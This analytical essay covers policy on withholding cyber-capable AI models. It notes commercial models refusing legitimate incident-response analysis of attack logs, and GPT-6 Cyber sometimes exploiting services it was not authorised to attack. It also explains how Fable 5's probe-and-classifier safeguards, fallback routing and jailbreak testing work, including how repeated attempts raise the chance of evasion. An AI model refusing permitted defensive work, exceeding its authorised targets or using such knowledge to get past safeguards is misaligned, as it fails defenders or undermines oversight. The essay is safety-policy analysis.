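Mosk could see when a software maker released a fix, but not how many customers installed it. Earlier research he cites shows that many organisations are slow to install fixes. His results therefore describe how well firms repair their software, not how secure that software is on their customers' machines.

The same models have made installing patches more urgent. Help Net Security reported in April that Mythos Preview puts pressure on organisations' patching schedules because it can write exploits for known flaws by itself. A model too weak to find a flaw may still be able to work it out from the patch, so some users will be in more danger after a fix comes out than before. Withholding a model can delay the discovery of new flaws but does little about this problem.

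### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose defenders with a restricted model find 1,000 serious flaws in the first month, each affecting the same number of machines. Maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month, and attackers get an equally capable model after six months. By then, maintainers have fixed 600 flaws. If half of all users have installed each fix, defenders have removed 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the original exposure.

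| Invented case | Flaws found | Months until attackers have an equal model | Flaws fixed by then | Users who have installed each fix | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 6 | 600 (60%) | 50% | 30% |
| Earlier substitute | 1,000 | 3 | 300 (30%) | 50% | 15% |
| Faster installation | 1,000 | 6 | 600 (60%) | 80% | 48% |
| More flaws found | 2,000 | 6 | 600 (30%) | 50% | 15% |

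In this example, finding twice as many flaws halves the percentage but leaves the same number of machines safe, because maintainers were already fixing as many flaws as they could. In reality, a longer list might still help if it let maintainers choose the most dangerous flaws first. Getting more users to install fixes increases protection without a better model or a longer head start.

In the starting case, 70% of the exposure remains when attackers catch up. This consists of 40% for which no fix exists and 30% for which users have not installed the available patch, which attackers have been able to study. Withholding may still have been worthwhile, because if the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers could have searched for all 1,000 flaws while maintainers were working on the first hundred.

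### When withholding raises or lowers welfare

A head start is worth less if attackers can find another model before the defenders who were left out can. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this comparison mathematically for four policies: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders early access and then publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with almost no safeguards.

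The model includes a large population of defenders and two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute when they cannot get the restricted model. Opportunistic attackers generally do not, and become dangerous mainly when a capable model is easy to obtain. The main variables are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Commey's illustrative value |
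|---|---|---|
| λ_S | Rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute; their average wait is 1/λ_S | 0.95 a year (about 13 months) |
| λ_D | The same rate for defenders without access | 0.70 a year (about 17 months) |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection | 2.5 a year (about 5 months) |
| τ | Length of the head start before the developer publishes the weights | Chosen to give the best result, up to 2 years |
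| q_S, q_D | How much the model adds to the abilities of attackers and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| n, η | Range of software that defenders cover, and how much wider participation adds to defence | n from 0.18 to 1; η = 0.55 |
| m | Continuing harm from opportunistic misuse | 0.62 with weights published without safeguards |
| b | Other benefits of access, such as privacy and competition | 0.08 to 0.40 |
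| I | One-time loss from a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights | 0 to 0.52 |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives less weight to later years | 0.35 |

Commey first calculates how far attackers' abilities exceed defenders' at any time:

capability gap = existing gap + q_S (once attackers have a model) − (q_D + η × n) (once defenders have one)

Harm grows with this gap, and a large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Welfare is then:

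welfare = discounted total of (b − harm from the gap − m) − I

If λ_S is greater than λ_D, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with a capable model than the excluded defenders get. Under Commey's illustrative values, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of defenders. Publishing the model at the start would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, if the model is equally useful to both groups. But it would also help opportunistic attackers, almost none of whom would otherwise have found a substitute. For this reason, restriction can be the better policy even when it barely delays a hostile government.

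Withholding a model does more good than harm when opportunistic misuse would be severe, when sophisticated attackers would be slow to find a substitute, or when releasing the model would cause lasting damage. It does more harm than good when the attackers who matter most already have a similar model and the policy mainly keeps useful tools from defenders. The harm is also greater when many independent defenders would use the model to protect software that the selected partners do not cover.

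For temporary withholding, Commey derives the probability that a selected defender has working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights:

probability = μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the defender's chance of beating the attackers if the head start never ended. The second reduces that chance to account for the developer publishing the weights at time τ. With the illustrative values and a head start of 1.72 years, the best length by Commey's calculation, the probability is about 72%. If defenders instead took two years on average to deploy protection and attackers found a substitute in three months, a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only about 11% of the time, so a longer delay can't make up for very slow repairs.

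Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Narrowing the range of values lowered the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and widening it raised the share to 32.3%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when the severity of opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

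The Hugging Face break-in in July shows that safeguards against attackers can also delay defenders during an emergency. The company's response team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which shows that such models can be a useful fallback. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or test how well they would have done the work.

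However, downloading a model does not always make it usable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI processors for running Kimi K3. A small hospital is unlikely to have these, but a state agency could easily afford them, so publishing the weights may help a sophisticated attacker sooner than it helps many defenders. Commey's calculations with deployment delays support this, since immediate publication did better than giving defenders a head start only when defenders could use the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

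Commey's model does not show whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview. It treats all access through a developer's own servers as controlled, whether that access is limited to vetted partners or open to the public with safeguards. Anthropic's realistic alternative to Project Glasswing was a public service with safeguards, rather than publishing the weights, so both options count as controlled access in the model.

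### Weaker models in better software

Another objection is that withholding one model does little if attackers can get similar results by building better software around a weaker one. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, using an open-weight model with only 1.2 billion parameters. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws. Several copies of the model worked together inside a larger system that searched the code for suspicious patterns, ran the program on test inputs the researchers had prepared, and detected memory errors. The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop.

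The researchers then removed the prepared inputs, the pattern searches and a step that corrected the model's labels. On its own, the model could not trigger any of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two and identified the type of flaw for one. Conventional tools had done nearly all the work, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the system against the same nine flaws. They therefore treat the perfect score as a result about their system on this one program, not as evidence of what a small model could do elsewhere.

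The experiment thus gives little support to the idea that a small model can replace Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment, AgentFlow, in which software automatically searched for better ways to organise a group of AI agents. Using a larger open-weight model, the agents found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and its maker confirmed them all. Two were critical flaws that let an attack escape the browser's sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which a state-backed group could afford. But AgentFlow did not test whether the system could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, or as many.

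Supporters of withholding can reply that few attackers have the skill to build such systems. Riegler and colleagues accept that lack of skill holds back a typical attacker, but not the state-aligned groups and large criminal organisations that most worry policymakers. They add that anyone can reuse a system once someone publishes it. They also accept that restricting a model gives defenders more time against particular exploits for particular products, and that it is a rational hedge because a developer's tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do. They call restriction necessary but not sufficient.

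### Checking a claimed head start

Outsiders can't easily check how much a head start achieved, because the developer chooses the partners and the partners keep unfixed flaws secret. A developer may also profit from restricted access whether or not it makes anyone safer. Commey argues that without records of how quickly partners deploy protection, nobody can distinguish a real head start from privileged access that protected no one. Riegler and colleagues are similarly concerned that companies control who can test their claims.

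Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers, but the secrecy can be temporary. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the software's maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Mosk could do his study without Anthropic's cooperation because the flaws eventually appeared in public catalogues. Government institutes have also tested Mythos Preview themselves.

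Public catalogues still lack the data that matter most for estimating the length of a head start. Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many new attackers a public release would create. Partners could supply the figures on protection by reporting how many flaws they had confirmed and fixed, how long each step took, and what share of their customers had installed the updates, none of which would reveal an unfixed flaw.

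## What a later product inherits from a shared base model

A developer that withholds one model goes on making others and sells some of them to the public. How much of the withheld capability these later models have depends on how they are related to the withheld one. The two may have identical weights and differ only in safeguards, or share a base model and differ in post-training. The developer may have distilled the later model from the earlier one. Or it may have pretrained a new base, in which case no weights carry over.

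| Relation | What the later product keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, different safeguards | Every parameter | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| Same base, different post-training | The pretrained network, sometimes with earlier post-training | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Distillation | Whatever the new model learns from the older one's outputs | DeepSeek-R1 and the small models that DeepSeek trained on its answers |
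| New pretraining | Data, methods and training tasks, but no weights | The Anthropic model whose pretraining the company has moved to January |

Models released under the same name may not share a base model. GPT-5.6 consists of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI treats all three as High in cyber capability. The shared name and rating are not enough to determine whether Terra and Luna were built on Sol's base model, produced by distillation, or pretrained separately.

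### The same weights behind different safeguards

When two products have identical weights, the later one inherits all of the earlier one's cybersecurity capabilities. A classifier or an account check can block requests to the model or answers to the user, but it doesn't change what the model is able to do.

A low completion rate is weak evidence that a model lacks that skill, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Sol completed hardly any of OpenAI's advanced security requests even with Daybreak Blue, which removes the classifiers around the model, so nearly all the refusals came from Sol's own training. Yet with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which requires the model to build attacks on Chrome's code engine. The two tests contain different requests, so the comparison between them is loose.

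### New post-training on the same base

The clearest evidence about models that share a base comes from OpenAI's specialised security models. OpenAI made the early ones by training its general-purpose models further. GPT-5.4-Cyber refused less than GPT-5.4 and could also analyse compiled programs (software in the form a machine runs, without readable source code). OpenAI presented this analysis as a new capability, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model*. It is hard to tell from that description alone whether OpenAI had taught the model a new skill or had stopped it from refusing to use one it already had.

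OpenAI's published scores for the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it built on GPT-5.5, do separate the two somewhat. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain may be small partly because both models were already close to the maximum. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, so the specialised model solved about 50% more challenges. Some of that gain could still come from fewer refusals, if GPT-5.5 refused any of the challenges.

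With GPT-5.6-Cyber, the change in willingness was much larger than the change in skill. OpenAI built it on Sol and trained it both to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and combining flaws into one attack. It completed 95% of the advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its results on tests of skill were mixed:

| Test | GPT-5.6-Cyber compared with Sol |
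|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Better |
| Finding zero-days in current open-source code and judging their severity | Better |
| Finding flaws and writing reports on them | Worse, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports |
| ExploitBench, 300 turns | Worse |
| ExploitBench, 600 turns | Closer to Sol than at 300 turns |

OpenAI concluded that the derivative had improved on some tasks it had trained for directly, but not enough to move from High to Critical. So Sol already had much of the derivative's ability. Still, OpenAI's researchers used the derivative to find two zero-days in Chrome's code engine that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. OpenAI did not report whether Sol would have found them too.

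Scores from different months can be misleading. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, and OpenAI later reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the newer model did better when OpenAI tested both together. OpenAI had moved the test to a new internal implementation between the two scores, so only scores from the same set of runs show what the extra training achieved.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

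Researchers disagree about what post-training does to a base model. If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model use abilities it already has, any product built on a capable base model has the dangerous ability in some form. If it builds new abilities, a product that didn't get the same training may lack the dangerous one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the former view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. Their measure, pass@k, gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds.

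For example, suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. A single attempt will usually fail, but 256 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. Training might raise the success rate on that problem to 60% while making the model stop using an unusual approach that another problem requires. The trained model would then be more reliable but solve a narrower range of problems. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already produced the trained models' usual kinds of solution, but less often.

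One objection to this measure is that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by faulty reasoning or luck, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. On that measure, the trained models kept their advantage with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by checking some solutions by hand and including programming tasks, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests.

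Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's outputs, so the experiment does not isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a plain base model.

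Both sides may be right about the training they studied. Short training on familiar tasks could mostly improve reliability, and longer training on unfamiliar ones could add methods the base model never used. None of the three experiments involved hacking, and all used models far smaller than the ones developers have withheld.

For security purposes, however, the difference between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less than the dispute suggests. An attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit works and try again, so even a rare success is useful. In a long attack, reliability also determines whether the model can finish. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete it in about 72%. Reinforcement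 learning could therefore turn a model that rarely completes the attack into one that usually does, even if it taught the model nothing new about any step.

### What passes through distillation

A distilled model can gain skills that its own base lacked or used badly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model of 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation, which trained it on worked answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, let a model solve problems that its base could not.

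These results concern mathematics and programming, but they make it likely that cyber capability also passes through distillation, at least in part. They do not show how much of the skill needed for a long attack would survive in a smaller model. That probably depends on what the larger model's outputs contain. A smaller model trained on thousands of worked exploits can imitate them directly, while one trained on ordinary programming answers would have to gain the skill by getting better at coding in general.

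When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, it reported growing misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models, according to CNA. Developers also use model outputs in their own training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, partly on synthetic data from other models. It did not name those models in its account of the training, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was restricted.

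Distillation can pass on more than the visible content of the outputs, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. After training, the student chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies were passed on in a similar way.

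The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that when two networks begin with the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. Traits did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 models of different sizes, despite their similar names, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers thought probably came from the same checkpoint.

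A preference for owls is a trait, meaning a tendency to choose one thing over another. The student already knew what an owl was, so a small change was enough to make it name owls more often. To exploit a browser, a model has to combine many skills correctly over thousands of steps, and the experiments give no reason to think that lists of numbers could teach that. A much simpler experiment did transfer a skill. A small network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits from a teacher's responses to random noise, without seeing a digit during training. But that student shared the teacher's starting weights, and recognising digits is far simpler than attacking software.

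The more plausible worry for a derivative is therefore its conduct. A company could remove every mention of hacking from its distillation data and still pass on a teacher model's tendency to ignore limits, if the teacher and the derivative started from the same base model.

### Why a new base may not leave the ability behind

A model built on a newly pretrained base does not inherit the old model's weights, but it may acquire the same cyber capability again. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber capability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. To find and exploit a flaw, a model has to follow values through a program, plan, run code, interpret failures and revise its approach. A good programming agent does all of this when it fixes an ordinary bug, so training each new model to program better will keep strengthening the skills an attacker needs.

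Opus 5 is the best test of this explanation so far. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on security tasks, and calls it an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. In its account of the training, Anthropic does not say whether the two share a base. The model's knowledge runs to May 2026, which shows that some of its training was recent, but a developer can also continue training an older base on newer text. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards off:

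| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source targets where the model at least caused a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets where it took control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. Still, it completed 99 exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2 for Opus 4.8, without deliberate security training. Exploit-writing therefore seems to be a harder use of the same general abilities, one that appears later as a model improves, rather than a separate skill that a developer can leave out. This conclusion assumes that Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, which outsiders cannot check. Ordinary programming data also contains a good deal about security, so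 a model can learn the subject even if its developer doesn't set out to teach it.

AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly protected networks. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer simulated network called "Doing Life", which adds antivirus software and other basic protections but still has no active defenders, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. It did worse than Mythos Preview on the simulated industrial control system. Anthropic put Opus 5 on general release, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, less than four months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a shared base model is the reason Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on small, weakly protected networks.

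GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. It solved far more of Irregular's challenges on real systems than Sol did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The pretraining advances suggest, but don't prove, that Astra has a new base model. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed to the improvement.

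### Suppressing a behaviour and removing a capability

A developer that wants to release a derivative safely can try to suppress the dangerous behaviour or remove the capability behind it. A model with a suppressed behaviour still has the skill in its weights but does not normally use it, as when Sol refuses a request. If the capability has been removed, the model fails even when it attempts the task, and it would have to be trained in the skill again. Because the two can look the same in an ordinary test, researchers train the model further and measure how quickly the ability returns. If it returns much faster than a model without the skill could learn it, most of the capability was still there.

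Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, and a method meant to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. The method lowered one model's score on the cyber questions from about 44% to 28%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing, and left its general knowledge nearly intact. But the model also got worse at ordinary computer security questions, which defenders need to answer.

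Later work suggested that much of the knowledge was still there. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues found that very little further training restored most of what that method had seemed to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest. They could hardly have deduced the remaining facts from the retraining data, so those facts must have stayed in the weights.

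Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning harmful material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data from which text related to biological weapons had been removed. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand.

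The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. That limitation would matter more for hacking, because a security agent normally has the target's source code and can look up technical documents, so it needs fewer memorised facts and relies more on reasoning about code. Filtering out articles about exploits might remove useful techniques, but a developer could hardly filter out programming and still sell a coding assistant. The experiment covered only biology, so how well filtering works against cyber capability is still unknown.

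De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, takes a different view of where the ability comes from. He finds it unsurprising that general-purpose models can assist in attacks if their training data includes the relevant literature. Filtering out that literature should help a great deal if it is the main source of the ability, but much less if Anthropic is right that the ability comes from general coding and reasoning. A developer could settle part of this question by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one without security texts, and comparing their ability to write exploits.

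De Gregorio also argues that anyone with an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards, or specialise it for attacks, at a small fraction of the cost of training it. He suggests developers might publish a model's core weights and restrict the components most useful for offensive work, though he concedes this would be technically difficult. If cyber capability depends on general skill, it is hard to see which components developers would restrict.

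Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how capable others could make it by training a version to be as strong as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This version still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the High threshold in either field. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what people could already do with open-weight models, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

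The study suggests that a model's existing abilities limit what further training can achieve with a realistic amount of effort. But later training methods may get more out of the same weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. The result is also specific to gpt-oss. The same reasoning would count against releasing a more capable model, because an attacker's training would start from a much higher level.

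### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without lowering its other abilities. It did not claim that these efforts had worked. Anthropic also has not said that the two models share a base, so Opus 4.7 is not known to be a weakened version of the withheld model.

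*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports from the model's system card that Opus 4.7 scored 73% on CyberGym, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 83% for Mythos Preview. (Anthropic had earlier given Opus 4.6 a score of 67%, and a change in its testing set-up probably explains the difference.) Opus 4.7's general capability rose in line with Anthropic's long-term trend. One would expect general capability to rise while cyber scores stayed level if the reduction in cyber capabilities had worked to some extent.

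A test that asks for exploits of flaws in the Firefox browser gives a less tidy picture. The models work on Firefox's code engine without the browser's outer protections. Opus 4.7 made partial progress in 45.2% of trials, about twice the 22.8% for Opus 4.6, so it was getting better at the early stages of exploitation. It still rarely finished the job:

| Model | Trials with a complete exploit |
|---|---|
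| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% |

The figures for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview come from thezvi and the rest from Anthropic, which may have changed the test between system cards. Anthropic ran 250 trials of Opus 5. If it also ran 250 per model in April, Opus 4.7 produced three complete exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, so the two performed about the same.

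Opus 4.7 was a less capable model than Mythos Preview in general, so the reduction does not explain the whole gap between them. To measure the reduction's effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction. Without that comparison, the level scores could equally mean that Opus 4.7 improved in areas that matter little for hacking. The scores also do not show how quickly further training would bring the ability back, so it is unclear whether Anthropic removed any skill or only discouraged the model from using it.

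Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with the new safeguards it had planned to try out, rather than relying on the reduction. Whatever the experiment achieved, Opus models did not stay weak at exploitation for long. Opus 5, released about three months after Opus 4.7, completed the Firefox task in more than half of its trials.

### GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber shows that a specialised model can outperform a developer's general flagship. According to ETV Bharat, it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while Astra, the flagship, had scored 42.4% at its release. The gap is about 53 of the 869 challenges. That is unlikely to be chance, but scores also depend on how long a model has for each challenge, so the comparison is reliable only if OpenAI tested both models under the same conditions. On a separate test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of them and Astra 32%. Both results are consistent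 with OpenAI's claim, reported by The Vanguard USA, that the specialised model is usually better even where Astra does not refuse.

Public information does not establish whether Astra and GPT-6 Cyber share a base. OpenAI named the parents of GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the reported details of GPT-6 Cyber's launch do not identify its parent. The models' names and their release two months apart suggest a close relation but do not prove one. If OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further, the six-point gap is roughly what specialisation added to an already dangerous model. If it used a different base, the gap does not show what Astra's weights could do after the same training. OpenAI could also have distilled a smaller model from Astra and specialised that.

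Comparisons with older models do not resolve this. Using one testing system, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for Sol. Its ExploitGym score was about 1.5 times GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%. Both gains reflect security training as well as whatever else OpenAI improved between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations.

OpenAI also changed how the model behaves during attacks. In tests of whether a model attacks only the systems it has permission to attack, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting other services 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Violations fell from about one in 18 tests to one in 1,400, while the model became much better at breaking into systems. A specialised derivative can therefore be more dangerous in a malicious user's hands even if it is less likely to attack the wrong target by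 itself.

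## How one model is offered in a public and a restricted version

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic gave the partners in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. The two versions have identical weights, so any refusals that Anthropic trained into the model are in both, and the difference must come from the software around it.

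By June, Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch. The company accepted that the safeguards would also block harmless work, because it wanted to release the model soon and thought it could make them more precise later.

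### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to tidy up some code, and then to write a working attack on a flaw in it. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens the whole conversation. The tidying looks harmless, so Fable 5 does it. The request for an attack looks suspicious, so the probe passes the conversation to a classifier, which is a language model. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks the request.

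If the model's safeguards block a programmer's request in Anthropic's own apps, the programmer still gets a reply, but from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells them about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse too. Other companies' software usually reaches the model through a programming interface, where a blocked request fails by default and returns a category of reason. The software's developer can write code to try again with another model, or turn on automatic switching.

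The switch matters much more for some tasks than for others. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 reproduces 78.1% of the known flaws in CyberGym and Mythos 5 reproduces 83.8%, so a user who needs help with a known flaw loses little. But on the Firefox test, Mythos 5 completes an exploit about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 offers an attacker nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 does, which is true only while the safeguards work.

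Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and attempts to distil Fable 5. The distillation classifier also protects the cyber safeguards, because a competitor's copy of the model might not have them.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look innocent. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and future models of similar strength for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. It promises not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It also uses the data to find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. Some business customers disliked the policy, and Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it has real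 drawbacks.

### What the classifiers are meant to block

Defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so Anthropic had to decide which requests to block even though some honest users need them. In July Anthropic published the four categories it had trained the classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from security software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
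| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can better confirm who the user is |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, investigating incidents | Allow it; any block is probably a mistake |

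Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. A classifier is never certain, and some harmful requests look almost harmless, so blocking only the requests that are probably harmful would let some harmful ones through. Anthropic therefore blocks anything that does not look clearly safe, and for Fable 5 it made the margin wider than in any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only work that Anthropic considers low-risk.

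The line between the second and third categories is hard to apply. It depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, but how hard a flaw is to find may become clear only after someone has found it. A classifier has to classify a request while the search is still going on. Anthropic later moved this line.

### How the safeguards performed in tests

Anthropic's cyber evaluations of Fable 5 test whether the classifiers recognise cyber work when nobody is trying to fool them. For these evaluations, Anthropic stopped blocked requests altogether instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and it reports that the model made no progress. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs after an average of 27 turns, so the model had typically done some preliminary work by then.

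About 0.7% of runs (3 of 410) went unflagged, which is low for a single attempt. But if each attempt independently had that chance of going unflagged, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one unflagged run. Real attempts aren't independent, and an unflagged run might not produce an exploit, but the risk from repeated attempts is why Anthropic also has to watch for accounts that keep trying.

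Attackers will try to fool the classifiers, so Anthropic and outside testers tried as well. They used realistic attack tasks that Opus 4.6 or 4.7 could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed at one, the testers could then be fairly confident that the safeguards were responsible, and not a lack of skill. The most serious possible result was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports these results from before the launch:

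| Test | Model under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task; none universal |
| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, up to 400 turns a task | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards |
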